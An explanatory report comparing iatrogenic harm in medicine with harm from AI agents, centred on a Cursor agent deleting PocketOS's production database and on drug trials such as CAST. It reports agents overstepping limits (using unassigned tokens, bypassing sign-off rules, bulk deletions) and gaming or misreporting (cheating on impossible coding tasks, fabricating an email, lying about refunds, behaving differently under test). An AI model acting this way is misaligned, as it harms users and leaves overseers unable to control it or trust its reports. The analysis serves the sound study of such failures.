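# Unanticipated consequences and iatrogenic harm as precedents for AI

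## What is harm caused by helping, and why compare it with AI?

Iatrogenic harm is harm that a treatment, or the person giving it, does to the patient. The word comes from the Greek for "physician" and "origin". Morris, McCloskey and Bulman (2022), in *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care*, trace its first explicit use to a 1924 psychiatry textbook, whose author had in mind suggestible patients who reacted badly to a diagnosis. Doctors outside psychiatry took up the word after the Second World War, when colleagues were misprescribing penicillin at an alarming rate. Researchers in social work later coined "sociatrogenic" for damage done by social services. "Iatrogenic" now loosely covers harm from any attempt to help.

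AI agents now help people too. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as answering questions. Agents have been in general use for only a few years, and the record of their accidents is short and patchy. This report compares them with doctors and social reformers because those groups have been hurting people by accident for far longer, and some of them measured the harm.

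### Unintended, unforeseen and worth it anyway

An unintended consequence is a result the actor did not aim for, whether or not they foresaw it. An unanticipated consequence is one the actor did not foresee, whether good or bad. The second term comes from a 1936 essay by the sociologist Robert Merton on why people so often fail to foresee the results of their deliberate actions. Many writers now use the terms as synonyms, which obscures whether anyone foresaw the harm. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy does not want the patient's hair to fall out but knows it probably will, so the hair loss is unintended but anticipated. The remedy for a harm nobody foresaw is better knowledge, while a harm somebody foresaw and accepted raises the questions of whether the trade was fair and who agreed to it.

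In *Indirectly doing harm*, a column in the medical journal BMJ, Christakis (2009) describes a 50-year-old man with tuberculosis who takes the recommended drugs for a year. His cough clears, but towards the end of the year he feels weak and sick. His doctors find severe liver damage, which occurs in about 2% of patients his age on this treatment, and he dies of it within a month. The treatment killed him, but prescribing it was still right because untreated tuberculosis kills much more than 2% of patients.

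So iatrogenic harm alone doesn't show that anyone did wrong. The test is net harm, which compares how people fare with the intervention to how they would have fared without it. Unplanned benefits count too. Christakis gives the example of a heart drug that happens to relieve a patient's indigestion, a benefit that doctors often don't bother to record.

The sum gets harder when the harm lands on somebody else. Christakis's other tuberculosis patient, an aid worker, catches a strain that resists several drugs and dies within a month despite taking four of them. Misuse of antibiotics on other people had largely created that strain. Weighing a cure against a side effect in one body is ordinary medicine. Weighing one person's cure against a stranger's death is a different exercise, and Christakis leaves open how public health should do it. (The social critic Ivan Illich used "social iatrogenesis"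 for something else again, the way medicine changes how a whole society thinks about health.)

### How a trial finds harm that a doctor cannot see

Net harm depends on what would have happened without the intervention, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Comparing patients who got the drug with patients who didn't is unreliable, because doctors may give it to the sickest, who die more often anyway. A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning the intervention at random. With enough people, the two groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a large difference in outcome is probably due to the intervention.

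Take an invented drug. In the trial, 8 of every 100 treated patients die, and 4 of every 100 untreated patients die. Two figures describe the result:

- Relative risk is the one rate divided by the other: 8 ÷ 4 = 2. Treated patients died at twice the rate.
- Absolute risk difference is the one rate minus the other: 8 − 4 = 4 per 100. The drug caused one extra death for every 25 people who took it.

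Either figure alone can mislead. A drug that raises deaths from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 also has a relative risk of 2. A patient could reasonably ignore that increase, but a health service giving the drug to 100 million people could not, because it would cause about a thousand extra deaths.

The size of the trial matters too. If a drug did nothing, a trial with 100 patients in each group would still quite often end with 8 deaths in one group and 4 in the other by chance. With 1,000 patients in each group, chance would almost never produce 80 deaths against 40.

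A conscientious doctor gives the same drug to 100 patients and has no untreated group to compare them with. Ninety-two survive, and some of them thank the doctor. Eight die, about four of whom would have died anyway, and the doctor cannot tell from any single death whether the drug caused it. The doctor therefore has good reason to think the treatment is working, even though it does net harm.

### Helpers, careless helpers and enemies

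Medical writers disagree about how much blame the word "iatrogenic" carries. Of the 31 papers that Morris and colleagues compared across medicine and the social services, 13 presented the harm as an unlucky result of necessary care, 17 attributed it to mistakes or deviant practice, and some did both. A reader commenting on de Kok's *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, argued that iatrogenic harm can occur without anyone being at fault, and gave the example of a bruise left by a properly inserted needle. De Kok had defined such harm as preventable, but conceded that it does not always imply liability.

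Intent separates iatrogenic harm from abuse more clearly than blame does. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two invented nursing-home residents. Joe, who has dementia, refuses to wash. His daughter is coming for his birthday, so five staff clean him against his will, for the sake of his dignity. Two hold his hands and one murmurs "almost done, Joe" while he kicks and swears. Afterwards he is tearful and avoids them. Amy, who is bedridden, screams while a carer squeezes a spot on her back because the carer can't stand the sight of it. Morris and colleagues class Amy's case as abuse and Joe's as iatrogenic harm. Joe may suffer no less than Amy, but a rule that removes bad carers wouldn't help him, because his carers are good ones.

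Negligence means failing to take the care that accepted practice requires. It is hard to classify here because a negligent helper can mean well. Misuse means that someone uses a useful tool to do damage. Hostile intent means that the actor itself intends the harm.

Writers on AI safety sort agent accidents along similar lines. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies harm by agents according to what the operator intended. It counts harm as unintentional when an operator gives an agent a mandate as broad as "resolve all complaints", and also when an agent follows malicious instructions planted on a web page. Here the second case is treated as misuse, because an attacker is involved even though the operator is innocent.

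*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It caps the probability of harm without human malice at 1 in 20,000 and splits this evenly between scheming, where an agent covertly pursues its own aims, and mistakes. It then addresses only scheming, leaving mistakes to a separate safety case outside the project. Medicine and social policy have more to teach about mistakes than about scheming.

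When the helper is a machine, "well-meaning" means only that the agent's actions serve the task its user set, with no attacker steering it and no hidden aim. This definition leaves open whether the system feels goodwill or anything else.

### What agents do, and how they go wrong

As of late 2026, AI agents write and run code, operate other programs through their on-screen interfaces and buy things with stored card details. Users can approve each step or hand over the whole job and read the result. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 documented incidents from two public databases. A person was involved each time the system contributed in 453 of them, and the agent took the lead in the other 242.

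The cases range from minor to serious. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Another user asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop, and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with some 15 years of family photographs was gone. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

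More skill would not obviously have prevented these harms. Skill helps an agent reach its goal, but the trouble often lies in what the user left out of the goal because a human assistant wouldn't need to be told. *CONTRA* (2026), a study that searched for dangerous configurations of personal agents, found that the agents occasionally read vague instructions in extreme ways and deleted files or messages in bulk without checking first. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) exposed agents to everyday errors, such as a missing file or a dead link, with no adversary involved. Instead of simply reporting the error, the agents kept trying to help, and often probed systems or got round access controls without authorisation. Jha and colleagues argue that more capable models are more inventive at getting past obstacles and also less safe when they do so.

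*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events, including 92 safety failures that no adversary triggered. Of those 92, 87 had real consequences for somebody. This shows that agents can cause harm without an adversary, but not how often they fail or how often their failures cause harm, because harmless mistakes rarely make the news and the registry doesn't count the jobs that went well.

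### What a precedent can support

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* reviews many comparisons for AI and argues that the choice of comparison affects policy. That is a reason to be careful about what makes a comparison good.

An argument from precedent starts from two things that are alike in some known respects and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other. This form alone gives the conclusion no support, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "has the same length as" among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect line segments of equal length to do so.

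Counting resemblances also fails in practical matters. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, partly because the consumer could not inspect the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a workman hurt by a defective crane. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the workman had been able to examine the crane and knew of the defect. The later courts followed the reason for the first ruling. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that it remains unclear why likeness between two situations is a reason to treat them the same way.

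The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions for an argument by analogy. In the older case, there must be a clear connection between the features the cases share and the result to be carried over, and no critical difference may stop that connection from holding in the new case. For harm, the connection is normally a causal mechanism. Doctors and AI agents both give fluent, confident advice, but that similarity supports no conclusion about deaths or deleted files. If doctors caused deaths because they could not see what happened to their patients, and agents cannot see what happens to their users, the comparison is worth discussing.

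Requiring an analogy to rest on a known mechanism can be too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and guessed correctly that they shared a thirteenth, attraction to metal points, though he had no causal account linking it to the other twelve. But he treated the likeness only as a reason to run an experiment, and most analogies justify little more than that. A good precedent is a reason to check for a danger, but it does not establish how probable the danger is.

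We can find the mechanism in a precedent by asking what caused the harm, what hid it, and what exposed it. Knowing the cause is not enough, because a harm that everyone sees immediately usually stops early. In the cases that killed many people, something also hid the harm.

Iatrogenic harm, like harm from AI, can have several causes at once. Twelve of the 31 papers in the review by Morris and colleagues attributed harm to systems, and no single prescriber created drug-resistant tuberculosis. De Kok therefore overstates the difference when he argues that iatrogenic harm usually traces back to one act by one accountable person, while harm from AI arises from data, code and institutional habits together. He expects this difference to make causes harder to establish for AI.

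That disease is a fair test of the three questions. Misused antibiotics caused the harm by leaving alive the bacteria best able to survive them. The harm was hidden because it fell on strangers later, while the patient being treated often got better. It became visible when patients failed to respond to the standard drugs.

Two incidents from the collection by Wang and colleagues can be compared with bacteria evolving resistance to a cure. In the first, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, sent to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's high-level access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to sign off, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. This also harmed strangers, but the harm was visible because customers notice when a service stops. The second incident, involving the app-building tool Lovable, is a closer match. Lovable's agent wrote an access check that let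 in the people it should have kept out, and the fault went unnoticed into more than 170 apps. It could harm people who had never dealt with the agent, and that harm could stay hidden. Unlike bacteria, though, a faulty access check doesn't evolve, and it stays the same until somebody finds and corrects it.

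## Why do competent, well-meaning actors fail to foresee the results?

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), Robert Merton gave five ordinary causes of unanticipated consequences: ignorance, error, what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", basic values, and public predictions that change what they predict. Earlier writers had often put such results down to providence or fate. Merton considered only purposive action, meaning conduct in which somebody has a goal and a choice of ways to reach it.

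Robert Merton warned against assuming that unforeseen results are bad, or that people other than the planner will see the intended results as good. He also did not think his list of reasons why people fail to foresee results proved that social planning must fail. Opponents of reform have often made that argument since, and the economist Albert Hirschman criticised them for it.

Merton was writing about people, but testing his causes against a real accident can help show how far they apply to AI agents. The nine-second deletion of a company's live database is a good candidate because the company's founder and the firm that hosted the data both published accounts of it.

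### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run their bookings. The accident happened on Friday 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page, and the founder, Jer Crane, posted an account the next day. According to that account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in staging, a practice copy of the system. When it ran into login credentials that didn't match, it searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program log in to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one command to Railway, the hosting company, and Railway's system deleted the volume, or virtual disk, that held the production database, the one customers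 used.

The volume also held its own backups. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway had restored the data by Sunday, within about 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. The incident caused a frightening weekend and a lot of unpaid clerical work, but the permanent loss was much smaller than Crane first feared. Other users have had similar scares. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in September.

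News reports got parts of the story wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib describes Cursor as Railway's own editor. In fact, the San Francisco startup Anysphere made Cursor, as WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) explains, and SpaceX completed its purchase of the tool only on 14 August, according to Verdict (2026).

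Crane and Abdelwahab, the two parties closest to the accident, disagree with Smith about the credentials. Both describe a Railway token on the user's own machine, with Abdelwahab giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a safer token. Crane complains that every Railway token had full permissions and that nobody could restrict them. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had access to the whole account, but he concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and steered users towards more access than they needed.

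### Can the agent's own explanation be trusted?

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it produced what he calls a confession. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking or reading Railway's documentation, and that it should have asked first. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record", and it became the most quoted part of the story.

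Merton thought it was hard to establish what anyone had meant to do, because people supply purposes afterwards. His example was a rider who is thrown from a horse and says he was simply dismounting. The best test he could suggest was whether the stated purpose makes sense given the act, the situation and what we know of the actor.

The PocketOS agent accepted blame freely. If that was an error, it was the opposite of the rider's. One of the rules the agent said it had broken forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, but deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The agent may have sensibly extended the rule to a worse act, or it may have written the kind of apology that an angry question tends to produce.

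There is some direct evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 can misread the cause of its own behaviour. Its system card, a safety report Anthropic published in February 2026, describes a test in which a tool gave the model a wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491, which looked like a lie. Researchers traced the computation inside the model and found that it had worked out the right answer before calling the tool, and that this earlier result had overridden the tool's output. Yet after the model answered, internal features that researchers associate with deception became active, so the model was representing its act as deceptive although deception had not caused it.

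One experiment on one kind of mistake doesn't prove the PocketOS confession false. The confession also passes Merton's test fairly well, since a wrong guess about staging would explain the command. But it should count only as a plausible theory of the accident. The token, the command and the missing confirmation step are better established, because Crane and Railway both attest to them.

### Ignorance, and what it costs to find out

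Ignorance is a useful explanation for a failure of foresight only if we name the missing fact and ask who could have learned it and what that would have taken. People often say after a disaster that they would have foreseen it if they had known enough, but Merton pointed out that this is circular, because "enough" here means "enough to foresee it".

Merton described several reasons people lack the knowledge to foresee results. Sometimes nobody has it, because we know only tendencies in human behaviour, and the same act turns out differently on different occasions. Sometimes the result depends on too many small, interacting circumstances for anyone to trace, and we call it chance. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists this complexity as a separate source of unanticipated consequences, though Merton's essay treats it under ignorance.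 And sometimes the knowledge is available, but people have to act before they can get it or have better uses for their time. Merton remarked that an economy could not work if everyone in it were a social planner.

Chance played some part at PocketOS, because the token happened to be in a file that the agent searched. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), a philosophical paper on why AI systems do things nobody asked for, predicts that complex systems will produce some accidents like this, in which separate chains of causes cross without anyone intending it.

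Somebody could have filled the other gaps. Crane didn't know that a token for managing domains could delete a production volume, and writes that he would never have stored the token if he had. But Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Crane quotes that warning, with some bitterness about where Railway put it.

For a busy founder, reading every page of a supplier's documentation is the sort of demand on time Merton had in mind. An agent has less excuse, because it can read a page in seconds, and this one didn't, if the confession is right. But checking takes agents time too. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 checked its work more thoroughly than the previous model, Opus 4.5, but sometimes spent too long studying the surrounding code when the job was to change three known values in a file. An agent that investigated everything would be slow and expensive,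 and users would switch it off. They need one that investigates more when the next step could destroy something.

### Error and habit

Error means holding a false belief. Merton thought people could err at any stage: in sizing up the present situation, inferring what will follow, choosing what to do, or doing it.

The PocketOS agent seems to have gone wrong at the first three of these. It assumed the volume belonged only to staging, and expected that deleting it would fix the credential problem without affecting anything outside staging. It then chose an irreversible step instead of asking its user. It carried out that step correctly, with a well-formed command that did what it was supposed to do. If the agent had mistyped the command, it would have caused no harm.

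Merton singled out habit as a common source of error. People repeat an action that works until it becomes automatic, and then they don't notice when the conditions that made it work have changed.

The comparison with an agent is loose here, because a person forms a habit over years on the job, whereas an agent gets its dispositions from training, which strengthens whatever succeeded there. In a disposable practice environment, deleting a broken component and starting again is often the right move. An agent trained on many such successes might well do the same to a disk that holds the only good copy of the data. This is a guess about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and listed over-eager behaviour among the most common worrying patterns.

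The factor fits Railway much better. Its API, the interface through which programs send it commands, had always carried out any properly authenticated command at once. That suited automated scripts, which engineers wrote and tested in advance. People using Railway's website had 48 hours to undo a deletion. Agents, which arrived later, improvise like people but use the interface built for scripts. Abdelwahab admits that the assumptions behind the API "are getting stretched". This could happen without anyone at Railway making a bad decision, because a rule that had worked for years stayed in place while its users changed.

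### Does an agent have interests or values?

Merton used the phrase "imperious immediacy of interest" to mean wanting the immediate result so much that one doesn't consider the others. He added that such action can be rational for its own purpose. But it also has effects well beyond what the actor cares about. A couple who have fewer children to save money do save money, but they also change what it is like to grow up in that family. When many couples do the same, they change how fast the population grows.

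An agent that deletes a disk to clear a login error appears to be pursuing an interest, but it is unclear whether it has one. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability for agents, holds that they already promote goals of their own. It cites a version of ChatGPT that learned to flatter users because training had rewarded positive responses, and simulations in which leading models attempted blackmail. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* instead attributes the goal to developers, who impose an end on the system through training, testing and limits on its use. On this account, the system then does whatever serves that end, including things nobody specified.

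Both accounts predict that an agent will sometimes take steps its user never wanted, so the deletion can't show which is right. They differ more in the remedies they suggest. A person who neglects side effects out of self-interest may respond to a fine or the threat of losing a job, but there is little reason to expect the same of an agent whose narrow focus comes from its training and instructions. It would be more direct to change the training or instructions, or to take away the token.

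Instructions affect a model's behaviour, but unevenly. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. With minimal instructions, the model cheated on 50% of them. When the prompt told it to write a general solution and report unreasonable tasks, it cheated on 23%. But when it operated programs through their on-screen interfaces, it frequently improvised unauthorised workarounds even when its instructions discouraged this. In one case, it couldn't find an email it was meant to forward, so it wrote the email itself.

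An instruction can also narrow an actor's focus. The testing company Andon Labs had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business, and told it that its bank balance at the end of the year would be the sole measure of its success. The model colluded with other players on prices and lied to customers about refunds. Anthropic now cautions developers against telling this model to maximise a single narrow measure. The example fits Merton's account only partly, because in at least one case the model considered the consequences and discounted them rather than overlooking them. Before keeping one customer's $3.50, it wrote that withholding the refund was dishonest and might bring bad reviews.

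In the PocketOS case, the clearest interests were those of the people involved. Crane accuses the industry of connecting agents to live systems faster than it makes those connections safe, and notes that Railway was promoting a new connection for AI tools the day before the deletion. Crane is an injured party, but he was also in a hurry. He told ABC News, "We're all using these tools and moving at lightning speed."

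People acting on basic values, unlike those acting on interests, feel bound to act whatever follows. Merton's example comes from the sociologist Max Weber. Some Protestants held that God required hard work and plain living. They grew rich by working hard and spending little, and their wealth then eroded the plain living. Because they were doing their duty rather than pursuing riches, they had no reason to ask where it would lead.

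The closest parallel among AI agents is probably the unprompted whistleblowing that Anthropic observed in Opus 4.6. In simulated organisations that were concealing serious harm, such as the contamination of a public water supply, the model leaked confidential documents to regulators or the press at a low but persistent rate. A person who did that might well be acting on a basic value, but the model could equally be following a pattern learned from stories about whistleblowers. The difference may not matter for Merton's purposes, as long as the pattern crowds out other considerations. Basic values do not obviously help explain the PocketOS case. The only value-like commitments on record there were written rules against guessing and destructive commands, and the agent's actions went against them.

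### When a prediction changes the result

Merton's last cause is that a public forecast can change what it predicts. Marx forecast that workers would grow ever poorer. In Merton's view, this helped persuade workers to organise, and their unions then bargained for better pay, which made the forecast less true. Announcing the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, has no effect on the comet.

Something similar happened after the PocketOS deletion. Crane warned that his company would not be the last unless the problem got attention. His post drew more than 6.8 million views, and within days Railway had extended its 48-hour undo period to deletions through the API. It is unclear how much the publicity contributed, because Cooper told ABC News that the improvements under discussion were already in development.

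A company's promise of safety can make an accident worse if it leads people to take fewer precautions. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop an agent from destroying a production system, and Crane said after the accident, "I thought we were protected." His remark is consistent with this effect but doesn't establish that he would otherwise have kept better backups.

Merton believed that a published forecast could change the behaviour it predicted only if that behaviour was human. AI agents complicate this division, because they are machines but can often tell when someone is studying them. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on more than a hundred coding scenarios, some of which involved wiping data volumes, and found it more consistently cautious than Opus 4.5. Eleven weeks after the system card came out, Opus 4.6 wiped a data volume belonging to PocketOS. The test results may still have been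 accurate, because a model can be more careful on average and still do something reckless once in a very large number of jobs. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found that when it showed Opus 4.6 a test and a real conversation side by side, the model picked out the test 80% of the time. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, forecasts based on tests will be too optimistic. This differs from Merton's mechanism, because the agent is responding to the test and not to a published forecast, but it causes much the same trouble for anyone relying on the forecast.

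### Who foresaw it?

All five causes explain why people fail to foresee results, so they don't apply to a harm that somebody expected and let happen. Merton's original word, "unanticipated", excluded such cases, but he blurred the distinction in a later book, *Social Theory and Social Structure*, by using "unintended" as a synonym, and most social scientists followed him.

The standard account of China's one-child policy shows the harm in confusing unintended consequences with unanticipated ones. By 2010, 118 boys were being born there for every 100 girls, and scholars often describe the imbalance as an unintended consequence. The government didn't want it, but according to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, officials had anticipated that some rural couples would abandon or kill their daughters, and they barred scholars from researching the question. More research beforehand would not have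 helped much, because officials already expected the harm and had judged it acceptable without giving the people who would suffer it any say.

*That's important, but* (2023), a study of how computer scientists think about the side effects of their research, deliberately uses "unintended" for both foreseen and unforeseen effects. It also cites Parvin and Pollock's complaint that this loose usage lets people "abdicate responsibility for the perfectly foreseeable consequences" of their decisions.

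Crane plainly didn't foresee the deletion at PocketOS, but the danger was already on record at Railway. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, a customer had used the same API command to delete the wrong one of two volumes, and lost a production database. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer asks for help, and a Railway employee replies that such deletions are immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour undo period covers only the website. Yet Cooper's first response to Crane, as Crane quotes it, was that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". A company's support staff can know something that its chief executive doesn't, and it is then hard to say whether the company foresaw the harm.

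Anthropic had anticipated this type of behaviour, if not this instance. Staff testing Opus 4.6 before its release reported that when it needed to log in to the code-hosting site GitHub, it found and used somebody else's token instead of asking its user to log in. Another time, when one process it had started appeared to be broken, it shut down every process its user was running on that system. Anthropic published these incidents, judged the model about as trustworthy overall as its predecessor, and released it. Doctors reason in much the same way when they prescribe a drug with a known side effect, and Anthropic's decision may have been right. But unlike a patient, who can read the label and refuse the drug, the people waiting at the rental counters had never heard of Opus 4.6.

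The accident therefore calls for two kinds of remedy. Crane needed better information about what the token could do. More information would have done little for the people at Railway who already knew that a mistaken deletion was permanent. They had to judge whether immediate deletion was worth the risk to customers. Railway added the undo period quickly, which suggests that protecting customers would have taken little effort.

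Merton regarded questions of attribution, such as how much of this harm to blame on the agent, as treacherous. He wrote that, strictly, the consequences of an act are only the things that would not have happened without it. By that standard, the weekend's chaos was equally a consequence of the agent's command, the over-powerful token and an API that deleted data immediately. Cooper and Crane each spoke as if one necessary part of the cause were most of it. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, while Crane blamed Cursor and Railway.

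Merton expected several factors to be at work in any real case, and the earlier accident on 13 April helps to separate them here. A customer trying to fix a fault picked the wrong volume and lost a production database. Nothing in the customer's post about it suggests that an agent was involved. Ordinary human error and Railway's old rule were enough to cause the loss. At PocketOS, the agent added the search for a token that nobody had given it for the job.

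## Why did treatments that made biological sense kill patients?

Reading one page of documentation would probably have stopped the PocketOS agent. Cardiologists in the 1980s made a mistake that was harder to catch, because their reasoning was sensible and the treatment appeared to work. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, and survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives and prescribed them widely.

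Philosophers of medicine call this mechanistic reasoning, which means inferring that a treatment will help patients because of how it is thought to work, without measuring whether they end up better off. In this case, researchers eventually measured patient outcomes.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The trial, CAST for short, began in 1987. Its investigators recruited people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and felt few or no symptoms from them. They first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had passed this stage, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to receive a drug or a placebo.

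This design favored the theory because the drugs had already suppressed extra beats in everyone in the drug group. A failure to suppress those beats therefore couldn't explain a bad result.

The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarised the final analysis, gives the totals after an average of 10 months:

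- On encainide or flecainide, 63 of 755 patients died, or 8.3%.
- On placebo, 26 of 743 patients died, or 3.5%.

The difference of 4.8 deaths per 100 patients is roughly one extra death for every 21 people who took the drugs for ten months. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that in 1992 a later trial of the third drug, moricizine, also ended early because of higher mortality.

The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), helps explain why doctors hadn't noticed the harm. Only deaths were more common on the drugs. Fainting, heart failure, non-fatal rhythm problems and further non-fatal heart attacks were about as common on placebo. A doctor watching closely for side effects would have seen a better heart tracing and no particular cause for alarm until some patients died of the rhythm problems the drugs were meant to prevent.

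### Why suppressing a warning sign didn't help

Suppression of extra beats was a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. A heart recording shows within days whether a drug suppresses extra beats, but showing that the drug saves lives takes hundreds of patients and many months.

A surrogate can predict death very well and still be a poor target for treatment. Damage to the heart may cause both the extra beats and the sudden deaths, in which case a drug that only suppresses the beats would be useless because the damage would remain. For a drug to kill people, it must also have some other, harmful effect.

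The investigators could not explain the extra deaths in the drug group. The drugs may themselves have caused fatal disturbances of heart rhythm, which would fit the 43 deaths from arrhythmia in the drug group against 16 on placebo. That explanation fits less well with the deaths from shock after another heart attack, of which there were 11 on the drugs and 3 on placebo.

The potential benefit was also small. About 2% of patients on placebo died of arrhythmia during the trial. Even if extra beats had caused all those deaths and the drugs had prevented them, the drugs would have saved about 2 lives per 100 patients while exposing all 100 to their other effects. Unknown harms can outweigh the benefit of a preventive drug for people who feel well much more easily than the benefit of a cure for tuberculosis.

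Nobody knows how many people these drugs killed in ordinary use. *Reporting bias in medical research* quotes a book by Moore that puts the American death toll above the country's combat losses in wars such as Korea or Vietnam. In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) repeats a stronger claim from another book, that the drugs killed more people than that every year. The trial's numbers are much more reliable than any such estimate, which depends on how many people took the drugs and how closely those users resembled the patients in CAST.

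### A warning that stayed in a drawer

Some doctors had already seen a sign of the danger. In *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias*, an essay for the James Lind Library, Hampton (2015) describes a 1980 trial in which he and his colleagues randomly assigned 95 people with suspected heart attacks to either placebo or a similar drug, lorcainide. The drug reduced serious arrhythmias, as they had hoped, but nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo.

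The team wasn't worried, because about 10% of all the patients had died, as expected, and the causes of death formed no pattern. They had designed the trial to measure arrhythmias, and they followed the rule that an unplanned difference is only a hypothesis for later studies to test. That rule is sound because when a trial records many outcomes, a few odd differences will usually appear by chance. But if lorcainide had made no difference, ten deaths would split at least as unevenly as nine to one, in either direction, less than 2% of the time. Nobody ran the follow-up study that this result called for.

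*The Lancet* and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper. The manufacturer dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons, and the team moved on to drugs that dissolve clots. They added the words "publication bias" to the title and published the paper in 1993, after CAST had answered the question. Hampton admits that the lorcainide deaths could have been due to chance, but thinks the drug probably caused them. In 1988 another group had pooled 14 trials of such drugs and found the odds of early death about a third higher on treatment, though that too could have been due to chance. Including the lorcainide trial would have strengthened the evidence of harm.

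Hampton's team made an honest mistake, but that may not explain why the whole profession accepted the surrogate. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells the history as the philosopher Bennett Holman reconstructed it. Even Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory that extra beats trigger sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies held a conference to decide whether trials had to measure deaths or could measure extra beats instead. On Holman's account, most speakers favoured the companies' position, the organisers cut off critical discussion, and the FDA accepted extra beats as the measure although some of its staff had doubts. The companies then promoted the theory heavily to doctors.

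Leefmann assumes this account is right without testing it. If it is, the doctors who prescribed the drugs still meant well, but some of their confidence came from marketing, so a well-meaning helper can serve someone else's commercial interests without knowing it.

### Steroids for head injuries

The steroid case involved no comparable wrongdoing. Steroids reduce swelling, and a swollen brain is dangerous, so doctors gave them to people with head injuries for more than 30 years. A 1997 review of earlier trials also suggested that steroids cut the risk of death by 1 to 2%.

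The CRASH trial planned to recruit 20,000 patients to test whether steroids reduced deaths. It stopped at 10,008, after a committee monitoring the data revealed the interim results. The trial's report, *Effect of intravenous corticosteroids on death within 14 days in 10008 adults* (2004), gives 1,052 deaths within two weeks on steroids (21.1%) and 893 on placebo (17.9%). That is about one extra death for every 31 people treated, an increase the investigators could not explain.

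No doctor could have noticed this at the bedside, and a small trial could easily have missed it. With 100 patients in each group, chance would have made steroids look better than placebo about a quarter of the time.

### Babies on their fronts

Bad advice about how babies should sleep did more harm, and the people giving it had even less reason to suspect it was harmful. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, compared what 83 books and pamphlets had told parents since 1940 with what researchers could have known at the time.

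In 1944 the New York pathologist Abramson reported that two-thirds of babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down. A campaign against putting babies to sleep on their fronts followed. A year later the paediatrician Woolley tested the suffocation theory by covering babies' faces with blankets. The oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet, and babies moved when something blocked their breathing. Woolley rejected the theory, adding that it made bereaved parents feel guilty, and the campaign died out.

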